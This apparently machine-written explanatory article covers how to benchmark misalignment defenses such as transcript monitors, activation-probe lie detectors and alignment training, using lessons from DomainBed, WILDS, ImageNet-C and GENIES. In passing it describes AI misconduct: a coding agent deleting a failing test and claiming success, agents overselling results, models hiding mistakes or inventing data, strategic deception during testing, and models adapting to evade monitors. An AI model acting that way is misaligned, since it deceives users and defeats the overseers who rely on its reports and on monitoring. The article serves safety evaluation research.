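# How to benchmark defenses against AI misalignment at increasing levels of realism

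## Why defenses against misalignment are tested on substitutes

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers that researchers use to compare methods under the same rules. The methods compared here are defenses against misalignment. An AI model is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. For example, a coding assistant might delete a failing test and then tell its user that the program works. A defense is any method for detecting or preventing such behavior, and the subject model is the model that the defense watches, tests or trains.

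Some defenses are oversight methods, which examine the subject model without changing it. One example is a monitor, a second model that reads the transcript of a session (the user's requests, the subject model's replies and the commands it ran) and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. OpenAI runs a monitor over the agents that write code inside the company. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, by March 2026 it had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alarms of moderate severity, many of them over misbehavior that staff had deliberately provoked. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. Another oversight method is the activation probe, a small classifier that takes the subject model's internal numerical states as input. Several lie detectors are activation probes. An audit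 is a longer investigation in which people or other models search the subject model for hidden faults.

Alignment training changes the subject model itself. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, a version of GPT-4o had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code to misbehave well beyond coding, and the researchers trained it further on a narrow set of good data to undo the damage. Fixing a model would be better than monitoring it, but often looks much harder, as Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) observe in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They point to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, where the most promising protections still rely on monitoring after years of research.

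### Too few real cases

To test a detector, a researcher needs transcripts reliably labeled good or bad. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has such transcripts for the most worrying faults. They mean strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in somebody to bring about some outcome. A model that could do this, and that understood its own situation, might behave well throughout testing and badly after release. Developers can measure flattery and similar faults in ordinary behavior and train them away, but a strategic deceiver might work against the measurement. A detector would be most useful on such a model, whose transcripts are also the hardest to label.

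Confirmed cases are also likely to be skewed toward those that were easy to catch. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 research proposal by Anthropic researchers, points out that a model that deceives very well will evade the methods that could have confirmed its deception.

That record is short. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describes them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. Six cases are enough to raise concern but too few to measure how well a detector works. If a detector caught five of the six, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from about 36% to nearly 100%.

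It is easier to find many examples of less serious misconduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 analysis, reports severe overselling, in which an agent exaggerates its success, in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from the research lab Transluce. These cases are worth catching, but they may not resemble strategic deception. Smith and colleagues warn that behavior in the wild can be harder to label than behavior in the lab, because there are more innocent explanations to rule out, and that much of it may be closer to a learned reflex than to a plan. Real failures also become less useful for testing over time, because developers tend to train known failures out of the next generation of models.

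### Stand-ins, and steps toward the real thing

Researchers therefore test defenses on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known fault. The name comes from biology, and the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the approach to mouse studies, in which scientists create examples of a disease in the lab to understand it. A team might train a model to underperform on mathematics questions and to deny doing so. The approach is useful because the team knows which fault it put in.

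*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that tests on model organisms implicitly assume that the organisms represent deployed models well enough for the findings to carry over. This assumption can fail if training a fault into a model damages its general abilities or leaves a mark in its internal states that makes the fault unrealistically easy to find. It can also fail because results can depend on how the fault got into the model. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that several lie detectors that do well when a prompt tells the model to lie do far worse when it has been trained to lie.

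In machine learning, data are in-distribution for a method if they come from the same source as its training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with function calls, the commands an assistant uses to operate other software. In their example, every function call in a classifier's training data succeeds, and every conversation containing one is labeled "safe". When a call then fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked, the classifier labels the conversation safe, because it has seen only harmless function calls. Testing it on more conversations like its training data would not have revealed this weakness.

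Tests on model organisms are useful for real cases only to the extent that their results generalize out of distribution. The results may generalize well, and Smith and colleagues do not claim that detectors built on simple deception will fail on strategic deception. They argue that nobody can currently check, and a developer needs evidence that a detector works before relying on it for a decision as expensive as pausing deployment.

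One answer is to measure how well a defense keeps working as the test cases become more realistic. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes a spectrum of realism. It runs from models that can do the undesirable thing if someone trains or prompts them to do it, up to models that do it even though their developers designed the training to prevent it. A benchmark can divide such a spectrum into steps, each closer to the real cases the defense is for. For a lie detector, the lowest step might use models prompted to lie, the next might use models trained to lie, and a higher one might use models that picked up lying from ordinary training. Researchers then take a method developed on the lowest step and score it on every step, and the main result is how the scores fall. Even the top step will differ from a capable model that hides its aims, so predicting how the defense would perform on such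 a model still requires extrapolation, though from a trend instead of a single point.

### How to score a detector

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 transcripts, and the subject model misbehaved in 50 of them. The detector gives each transcript a suspicion score, and a human reviews every transcript that scores above an alarm threshold.

Recall is the share of bad transcripts that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of good transcripts that do. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so a recall figure means little without its false positive rate. To address this, evaluators can measure recall at a fixed false positive rate, setting the threshold to flag only a chosen share of good transcripts, such as 1%. A detector with 80% recall at a 1% false positive rate catches 40 of the 50 bad transcripts and flags about 10 of the 950 good ones. The reviewer therefore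 opens about 50 files. The detector's precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are bad, is about four in five.

Plain accuracy, the share of all transcripts that the detector classifies correctly, is 98% here, but a detector that never raises an alarm would score 95%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of bad transcripts caught and the share of good transcripts passed. The working detector then scores (80% + 99%) / 2 = 89.5%, while the one that never raises an alarm scores 50%, the same as guessing.

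The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad transcript above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The test set contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and a detector that orders 42,750 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.90.

Very different detectors can have the same AUROC of 0.90. One might rank 45 of the 50 bad transcripts above all 950 good ones and the other 5 at the very bottom. At a 1% false positive rate, it catches 90% of the bad transcripts. Another might rank 95 odd but harmless transcripts first, then all 50 bad ones, then the other 855 good ones. At the same false positive rate, it catches none. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the detector's threshold is well placed. A detector that ranks every bad transcript above every good one has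 an AUROC of 1.0, but if its threshold is above every score, it flags nothing and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Something close to this can happen when the threshold is set on one kind of data and the detector is used on another.

A test set with 5% bad cases is also generous. In eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents (agents that an attacker has redirected through planted text), attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, according to Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Deployment is likely to be much thinner in bad cases. If p is the share of transcripts that are bad, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

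precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

With R at 80% and F at 1% throughout, one million transcripts give the following.

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Bad transcripts | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the invented test set) | 50,000 | 40,000 | 9,500 | 81% |
| 1.8% (overselling, public sessions) | 18,000 | 14,400 | 9,820 | 59% |
| 0.1% (overselling, Transluce sessions) | 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
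| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

When 1 in 10,000 transcripts is bad, the reviewer reads about 125 false alarms for every true one, even though the detector's recall, balanced accuracy and AUROC are the same as before. For four in five alarms to be true again, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 2 in 100,000. A test with 950 good transcripts is far too small to show that. Even if the detector flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could still be around 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms per million good transcripts. The formula also assumes that good transcripts get similar scores in deployment and in the test. Deployment will include unusual but harmless transcripts of kinds that weren't in the test, so the real number of false alarms may well be higher.

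AUROC does not depend on the mix of good and bad cases, and statisticians disagree about whether this is an advantage. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* argues that it is, since guessing then scores 0.5 on every data set. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that readers draw the wrong conclusions from ROC curves when bad cases are rare. Both points apply to a benchmark with several steps. The steps will seldom have the same share of bad cases, so comparing them requires measures that don't depend on that share. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the detector needs its precision at the base rate they expect.

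Alignment training raises no alarms, so it can't be scored the way detectors are. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the minimum requirements as a defined set of prompts and an indicator that marks each answer as misaligned or not. The score is the share of misaligned answers before and after training. As with detectors, it matters how far the test prompts are from the training data, because a fault that disappears on similar prompts may remain on others.

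### What a builder has to decide

The rest of such a benchmark depends on three decisions: what to vary from step to step, how to choose between methods, and what to compare them with.

The steps of a benchmark can differ in many ways. The misalignment may come from a prompt or from training, the task may look staged or ordinary, and the subject model may be weak or strong. The model may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes it is being tested, whether or not it says so. If all of these change between two steps, the cause of a fall in the score is unclear. Benchmark builders also need to check that a higher step is more realistic. One measure is the realism win rate, which is how often a judge who sees a test transcript beside a real one mistakes the test transcript for the real one.

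Every method has settings, and a training run leaves many checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, so someone has to choose among them. Choosing by results on the final test makes that test an unfair measure of the method. A selection rule states in advance how to choose. A held-out step is a realism step whose data played no part in training, tuning or choosing a method. Feng and colleagues apply the same principle when they insist that nothing be tuned on out-of-distribution data. Choosing with data from the final test distribution is called oracle selection. It gives a useful reference for what a method could achieve with perfect choices, but nobody could make those choices in deployment.

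The obvious comparison for a specialized detector is a prompted baseline, a general-purpose model with no special training that is given the transcript and asked whether it shows the fault. An AUROC of 0.85 on a hard step may look respectable on its own, but the detector has so far added nothing if the baseline reaches 0.90 on the same transcripts.

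## What earlier benchmarks of distribution shift found

Computer vision researchers had to make the same three decisions in the 2010s. Their image classifiers did well on new pictures from a familiar source but often failed elsewhere, for example when a classifier trained on one hospital's scans was used at another hospital. Some researchers studied this problem as domain generalization, where a domain is a source of data, such as one hospital, one camera or one style of drawing. The developer trains a classifier on labeled examples from several domains and tests it on a domain left out of training.

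PACS, a widely used data set, has four domains: photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Researchers might train a classifier on the first three and test it on sketches, hoping that features that predict the label in every training domain will also predict it in a new one. For example, a sketch of a horse keeps the outline seen in a photo but not the texture of the coat.

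The plain way to train ignores the domains. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools all the training examples and adjusts the classifier f to make its average error as small as possible:

average error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct label, and ℓ a measure of how wrong the prediction is. Specialized methods add something to this goal. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. Group DRO gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for the problem.

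### DomainBed

It was hard to tell whether these methods worked, because their inventors had tested them on different data sets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Some papers did not explain how the settings were chosen, so the choice might have depended on test data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a software testbed called DomainBed and used it to compare nine algorithms, including ERM, on seven image data sets under equal conditions. The figures below come from the July 2020 version of the paper unless another version is named.

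For each algorithm, the study held out one domain at a time and trained networks on the rest, trying 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. It repeated this whole process three times with new random choices, so that the error bars would include variation due to luck in the search for settings. In total, it trained 45,900 networks.

ERM beat the best earlier published averages on four data sets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that this was due to a larger network, careful tuning, more training data in one case, and augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped and recolored copies of the images. When they trained the other eight algorithms under the same conditions, none beat ERM by more than one point on average.

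They compared the algorithms under three selection rules:

- Pooled validation, which they call training-domain validation. The researcher sets aside a fifth of each training domain, pools these parts, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- Leave-one-domain-out. For each combination of settings, the researcher trains several models, each without one of the training domains, and scores each model on the domain it missed. The settings with the best average win, and a new model trains with them on all the training domains. This assumes that the test domain is one more draw from the same population of domains.
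- Oracle selection. The validation set comes from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one look per combination of settings, at the final checkpoint only, and said that even so this was not a valid way to benchmark.

The name of the middle rule causes confusion. For example, *DGSAM* (2025) describes its protocol as leave-one-out cross-validation, but the protocol leaves out the test domain and selects models by pooled validation.

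| Selection rule | ERM, average of 7 data sets | Best other method, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

(MMD, like CORAL, pushes the features of different domains toward the same distribution.)

Leave-one-domain-out looks like a bad rule on average mainly because of one data set, Colored MNIST. ERM loses 17.8 points there under this rule, which accounts for about four fifths of its average loss of 3.2 points across all seven data sets. On the other six, it loses about 0.8 points on average.

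Colored MNIST is an artificial data set of handwritten digits in two colors, which a classifier must sort into two classes. Color strongly predicts the class, but in one of the three domains the relationship is reversed. ERM scores 34.2, which is worse than the 50 expected from guessing. A likely reason is the small number of domains. With one domain hidden for the test and another used for validation, each trial model trains on only one. If color predicts the opposite class in the validation domain, settings under which the network learns almost nothing can score higher there than settings under which it learns well. A misalignment benchmark with only three steps could have the same problem.

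Results on Colored MNIST also show how a selection rule can hide a method's strength. The paper that introduced IRM also introduced this data set, to illustrate the kind of false clue that IRM should learn to ignore. Under oracle selection, IRM ignores the clue to a fair degree and scores 70.2, against 58.5 for ERM. Under pooled validation, the two score about the same. Both rules selected from the same 20 random combinations of settings, so pooled validation passed over settings that worked well for IRM. This makes sense, because a classifier that relies on color can score very well on validation images from domains where color is a good clue. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) notes that most specialized methods beat ERM on toy problems like this one. In DomainBed, four of the eight specialized methods clearly did so under oracle selection, but under pooled validation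 all eight and ERM scored about 52.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, and that whoever proposes the method should also specify the rule.

### How far the ERM result goes

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) published a larger version of the study the next year, with 14 algorithms and 58,000 models. ERM's averages hardly changed, at 66.6 under pooled validation, 63.2 under leave-one-domain-out and 68.7 under oracle selection. The paper repeats that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point, but in its own results CORAL averages 65.0 under leave-one-domain-out, 1.8 points ahead of ERM. The paper also reports that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant with the number of trials run, which does not show that the methods are equally good. It advises practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

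The near-tie arose partly because many of the specialized methods are ERM plus a penalty, and tuning can reduce the penalty until the method behaves like ERM. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Moving ERM from an 18-layer to a 50-layer network added 3.7 points, which suggests, according to the paper, that much of the out-of-distribution improvement came from better in-distribution performance.

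Later summaries of DomainBed tend to be harsher than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's original paper. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says DomainBed showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz said their result did not refute earlier work, since some competing methods might still beat ERM with better implementations.

Some newer methods beat ERM. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared ten algorithms and found that SWAD ranked first in every comparison, leading ERM by 3.3 points under the usual protocol. SWAD looks for solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely change its error. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that combining many trained networks, either by averaging their weights or by pooling their predictions, also outperforms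 ERM, but this requires training all of them. The 2020 result is therefore best read as a finding about the methods of its time. Its procedure is still used, and *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows DomainBed's data splits and pooled validation, with a 50-layer network.

### WILDS and natural shifts

Few people need a classifier that learns from photos and then has to recognize cartoons. Anyone who did, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, could simply label some cartoons. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten data sets in which the shift is one that users of the technology actually meet. They worked with specialists in each field to choose the splits and the measures. Five of the ten show the pattern:

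| Data set and task | What changes in the test | Measure | In-distribution | ERM, out-of-distribution | Best of three specialized methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, finding tumors in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam, naming animals in photos | Camera location | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| FMoW, land use from satellite images | Year, with the worst region counted | Accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
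| CivilComments, toxic comments | Worst demographic group counted | Accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Py150, code completion | Code repository | Accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

(Macro F1 balances precision against recall for each species and gives every species equal weight.)

Koh and colleagues chose data sets that had large gaps, so these gaps do not measure how often natural shifts reduce performance. They also tested a driving data set with changes of weather, time and place, but left it out because they found no substantial drop in recognizing which objects were present. A benchmark of misalignment defenses built from steps on which known detectors fail would likewise exaggerate how fragile detectors are in general.

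A model can also score lower on new data because the new data are harder. To check for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model, where they had enough data, on a mixture that included examples from the test distribution, and scored both models on the same kind of test data. On the satellite images the second model reached 48.6, so the 16-point gap comes from unfamiliarity rather than harder images. In a data set of police stops in New York, models predicted whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one, and their accuracy differed widely between racial groups and locations. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help, so Koh and colleagues concluded that distribution shift was not the cause and that the data for some groups were probably noisier.

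The specialized methods generally failed to improve on ERM. The clear exception was CivilComments, where the worst group is a small minority in the training data and giving it more weight raised accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. The comparison was not quite even, because Koh and colleagues mostly tuned the settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods, searching separately only over the penalty weights of CORAL and IRM.

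WILDS differs from DomainBed in how it chooses models. Each WILDS data set has a separate out-of-distribution validation set, drawn from domains that are in neither the training data nor the test data. In iWildCam, for instance, the training photos come from 243 camera traps, the validation photos from 32 others and the test photos from another 48. Choosing ERM's settings on such a set gave results as good as or better than choosing them on in-distribution data. The largest difference was on the tumor slides (70.3 against 65.8), where results vary a lot from run to run, and three of the six data sets showed no difference. DomainBed had found that in-distribution validation worked better. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the disagreement, since WILDS data sets tend to have many domains, while DomainBed's have a few very different ones.

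### Gains from tuning alone

Even an out-of-distribution validation set can mislead, because its distribution also differs from the test set's. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of picking a checkpoint from the same training runs on iWildCam. The first way gave higher scores on the validation cameras (66.6% vs. 64.1%) but not on the test cameras (68.6% vs. 69.0%).

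The same researchers reran ERM on the satellite images, where its worst-region accuracy was 31.4%. Cutting the batch size (the number of images the network processes before each update) from 64 to 20 raised this to 34.4%. A higher learning rate and more frequent checkpoints brought it to 34.8%. Fish, a method designed for distribution shift, had a reported accuracy of 34.6%. Ordinary tuning therefore improved ERM by at least as much as Fish's reported advantage over the published baseline. Fish didn't get the same extra tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that Fish is useless. Two years later, *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023) found that ERM had higher average accuracy on these images than every other method it compared except the one it proposed.

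Irie and colleagues also found a possible shortcut in iWildCam. The data set covers 182 species, but half of the cameras recorded fewer than five of them. A classifier can therefore predict the species fairly well from the background alone. Misalignment data may often contain similar shortcuts, for example when most of the bad transcripts in a collection come from one task.

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the data sets and tested methods that can learn from them. Most of the methods did no better than ERM, which ignores unlabeled data. To check their implementations, the researchers also ran the methods on DomainNet, an older benchmark, with a shift from photos to sketches, and all but one beat ERM. FixMatch did very well on the sketches but scored 71.0 on the tumor slides, against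 82.0 for ERM.

Augmentation helped most consistently on the WILDS photos and slides. Without it, ERM scored only 70.8 on the tumor slides, and the random color changes happen to resemble differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Two methods that use unlabeled slides from the new hospital did better still, scoring 86.7 and 91.4. The ranking of methods on an artificial shift did not predict their ranking on a natural one well, which is a reason to keep at least one natural step in a benchmark even if it is small and expensive.

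### Leakage through pretraining

Most of these experiments started from a network that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, so a test domain that also consists of photos is hardly unseen. Yu and colleagues call this leakage of test information and looked for it by comparing fine-tuning with linear probing. Fine-tuning changes all of the network's weights, while linear probing changes only the last layer, so its result depends mainly on what the network learned from ImageNet. If the network were learning how to handle the test domain from the training domains, fine-tuning should perform better on the test domain.

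Fine-tuning a whole pretrained network often did no better than linear probing, which trains only a final layer. On OfficeHome, a data set of everyday objects in four styles, linear probing averaged 67.9 and fine-tuning 65.5. On PACS, linear probing scored 97.7 and fine-tuning 97.4 when the test domain was photos, but the scores were 45.9 and 77.1 when it was sketches. Linear probing generally compared better the more the test domain resembled ImageNet. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its new method improves the average on three data sets by 2.1 to 4.2 points when the pretrained part of the network stays frozen. But when the whole network is trained and PACS photos are the test domain, the new method, ERM and IRM all score about 95.

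Yu and colleagues recommend the strongest available pretrained features for anyone who wants a working classifier. In a benchmark, however, gains from pretraining can be mistaken for gains from the training method, so they suggest starting from networks that learned from images without labels, or from no pretraining. The ranking of the ten algorithms changed when they used two such starting networks and, where the data allowed, two test domains at a time. RSC moved from seventh to second on both new leaderboards. Fishr, a newer method whose developers had worked under the old protocol, dropped from third to eighth on one and to sixth on the other. Some of this movement is probably noise, since several averages in the middle of the table are within half a point of each other.

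Yu and colleagues also measured how much oracle selection can inflate a score. A researcher who follows DomainBed's rules could still use knowledge of what works on the test domain to narrow the range of settings beforehand. They propose requiring one choice of settings to serve several test domains, which reduced the gain from oracle selection but did not eliminate it. On one split of NICO++, a data set of objects against different backgrounds, the gain over pooled validation fell from 1.26 points with a single test domain to 0.72 with three. On a split of DomainNet, it fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

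More test domains also make it possible to compare how methods do in bad cases, not only on average. The standard DomainBed data sets have only four or six domains each. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers that too few for a meaningful comparison of bad cases, and warns that averages alone can mislead. DGSAM's evaluation adds the standard deviation across test domains, which at least shows whether a good average hides a failure.

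### What a builder can carry over

Benchmarks should compare methods together with their selection rules. The developer of an activation probe, for example, should state in advance how to choose the layer, training checkpoint and alarm threshold, and on which data. A simpler baseline detector should get as many tries at its settings as the probe, as ERM did in DomainBed. Oracle results should go in a separate column, next to the number of times the developer looked at the test data. If a probe does well with oracle selection but badly under its own rule, as IRM did on Colored MNIST, the selection rule needs work and the developer can keep the probe.

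Experience with WILDS suggests that validation on unfamiliar data is more reliable when there are many domains, but a ladder of three or four realism steps has as few as PACS. A builder can add domains by collecting several independent sources within each step, such as model organisms from different teams or transcripts from different kinds of task. It also helps to hold out more than one step and run the same detector, with the same settings, on all of them. Reports should give the score for every step alongside the average, since one unusual data set can account for most of a difference in the average.

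Finally, if the score falls at a higher step, the builder should check whether that step is harder even for a detector trained on similar data. If there are enough labeled transcripts, the builder can train a second detector on data that include some transcripts from that step and test it on the step's remaining transcripts. If this detector also does badly, unfamiliar data may not be the main problem, and the labels should be rechecked.

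### Where the comparison with language models is weak

Most remedies for leakage are impractical here. Nobody can train a large language model from scratch to test one monitor. Starting from a model that learned without labels doesn't help much either, because language models already learn that way, from text that contains many stories about deception and may discuss the benchmark itself. No step is therefore unseen, in DomainBed's sense, for a detector built on such a model. A benchmark builder can at most keep the held-out transcripts private and record each model's training data cutoff.

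Domains in the older benchmarks also have no order. Leave-one-domain-out evaluation treats the test domain as one more draw from a population, which is reasonable for a new camera trap. But realism steps are ordered, and the most worrying models lie beyond the last step, so a detector's average score over the known steps could overstate how well it will do on those models.

The most serious difference is that a tumor looks the same whether or not a classifier is examining the slide, while a subject model that knows about a monitor might adapt to it. Koh and colleagues left out settings where the data depend on the model, such as fraud and malware detection, where the people responsible adapt to the detector. Alignment training also changes the subject model directly, so the data used to test a detector can go out of date as soon as developers act on its results. If a detector's performance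 drops only slightly from one step to the next on transcripts from models that had no reason to evade it, that is weak evidence of how it would perform on a model that did.

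## Defining the steps of realism

Realism steps need an order, unlike the PACS domains, and that order depends on what the defense is for. A long session in a real code repository is a realistic test for a monitor of coding agents, but not for a lie detector in a medical chatbot. A builder should therefore start by describing the target case, including the fault, the kind of model, and the work the model is doing. One test condition is more realistic than another if it resembles the target case more closely in ways that could affect the defense.

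### What can vary

| Dimension | Far from most targets | Closer | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the fault | A prompt tells the model to misbehave | Researchers fine-tune the fault in, or mix it into normal post-training | The fault arises unprompted |
| Author of the text | A person or another model | The subject model writes only the last part | The subject model writes its whole side |
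| Task format | Single question | Chat | Agent task with tools |
| Capability | Small open model | Large open model | The model that the developer will deploy |
| Stakes | None, or implausible | Plausible but invented | Real |
| Resistance to detection | The model confesses when asked | Researchers train it to deny the fault | It evades detection of its own accord |

(Post-training is the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant.)

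The origin of a fault matters because it can leave its own traces. If a prompt tells the model to lie, a detector may respond to the instruction rather than the lie. Training the fault into the model removes the instruction, but Wang and colleagues cite a finding that interpretability results on model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe.

Whether the model wrote the text itself matters most for activation probes. A model reading someone else's lie may represent the statement as false without intending to deceive, so a probe that works on such text may have learned to detect falsehood rather than lying.

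Varying the task format matters because a model's weights only partly determine what it does. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) expresses deployed behavior as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the weights, S the scaffolding (prompt, memory, tools and interface) and C the context, including the users and the oversight. In the paper's example, one medical assistant answers a question about a drug interaction directly, while another with the same weights must first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies.

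It is hard to raise the stakes of a test along with the other aspects of its realism. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) ran agents in an environment that imitated a real deployment. On ordinary tasks, the best of the tested models could tell the resulting transcripts from deployment data only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the tasks offered a chance of sabotage, every model judged the transcripts more test-like than deployment data.

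Some variations broaden a benchmark's coverage more than they increase its realism. For example, Smith and colleagues also recommend varying what the false belief is about and why the model lies, as the lie-detection benchmark Liars' Bench does.

### Realism, difficulty and distance

It is easy to mistake a harder or less familiar test for a more realistic one. Suppose a team trains a lie detector on English trivia answers, some of which a prompt told the model to falsify. The team then tries three new test sets:

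| Test set | More realistic? | Harder? | Far from the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted lies about a village's population in 1911 | No | Yes, because hardly anyone knows the answer | No |
| The original trivia lies, in Welsh | No | Not for a detector trained on Welsh | Yes |
| Real coding sessions in which the agent claims to have run tests | Yes | No, because the log shows whether it did | Yes |

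The detector could fail on all three, but only the coding sessions provide evidence about a target such as dishonest coding agents. A prompted baseline that reads the log might do well on those sessions.

Distance from the training data depends on the detector as well as the test set. The coding sessions would be less distant for a second detector that had trained on similar ones, but they would be just as realistic. The steps should therefore be ordered by how closely they match the target, not by how badly existing detectors do on them.

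### Severity levels in image corruption

The best-known graded test of this kind is ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, to the ImageNet validation photos at five severity levels, giving 75 versions of each photo. Researchers are supposed to train their networks without these corruptions.

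Some corruptions are harder than others, so the scoring divides a network's error rates E by those of AlexNet, an older network. For corruption type c, summing over the severity levels s:

corruption error = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean photos, to measure how much the network declines. The two versions can disagree. ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet, and its corruption errors averaged 77% of AlexNet's. It did better on all 15 types of corruption, yet the relative version suggested that it was less robust than AlexNet. A lie detector can likewise have both the best score on the top step and the steepest fall, so a benchmark should report both measures.

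Severity levels work well for image corruption because a program can change one setting while keeping the photo and its label the same. Misalignment has a few such settings, such as the share of faulty examples in the post-training data or how openly a prompt asks for the fault. But the same level can have different effects depending on the setting. In *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses ImageNet-C, one kind of noise visibly hurt a vision model from level 3 and another from level 4. The researchers dropped level 5 because the corruption often hid the object altogether, which makes a picture more corrupted but hardly more like the photos people take.

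Hendrycks and Dietterich also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not help with other types. This is another reason to put several variants of a fault in each step.

### GENIES and loosely analogous shifts

Researchers can observe the shift that corruptions test, but the shift that matters most for misalignment defenses may be one that nobody can check. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) propose predicting what happens under such a shift from loosely analogous ones. They compare this to testing aircraft parts in wind tunnels. They argue that if a model trained on simple math questions also judges university-level ones well, it is more likely to do well on still harder instructions that nobody can grade.

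Their subject is reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. They built 69 shifts in eight categories:

| Category | Example of a shift |
|---|---|
| Skill | From programming to US history |
| Response quality | From comparing poor answers to comparing good ones |
| Difficulty | From easy to hard math |
| Similarity to pretraining text | From normal Python to Python with altered syntax |
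| Encoding | From English to Spanish |
| Context | From a history textbook to historical fiction |
| Unwanted personas | From ordinary instructions to ones that offer a bribe for disobeying |
| Spurious cues | From data where the better answer is shorter to data where it is longer |

Shifts in the first six categories are simply large. The last two categories test for particular ways a model might have learned the wrong thing.

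The results looked good on the large shifts. After training on programming questions, LLaMA-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. But when an instruction included an offer of $100 for disobeying it, models trained on ordinary instructions often chose the blatantly disobedient answer. Across the test sets, LLaMA-30B was right 66% of the time. It agreed 70% of the time with a much cruder rule, which picks the response whose text the model can predict better.

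Clymer and colleagues then selected 15 diverse shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly, and compared training methods by

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T,

where S is accuracy on the target data after training on the source data, Z is the accuracy of the crude rule, and T is the accuracy a model reaches after training on target data. If S is 75%, Z is 55% and T is 95%, the result is 20/95, or about 21%. Dividing by T allows for a target that is hard even with the right training.

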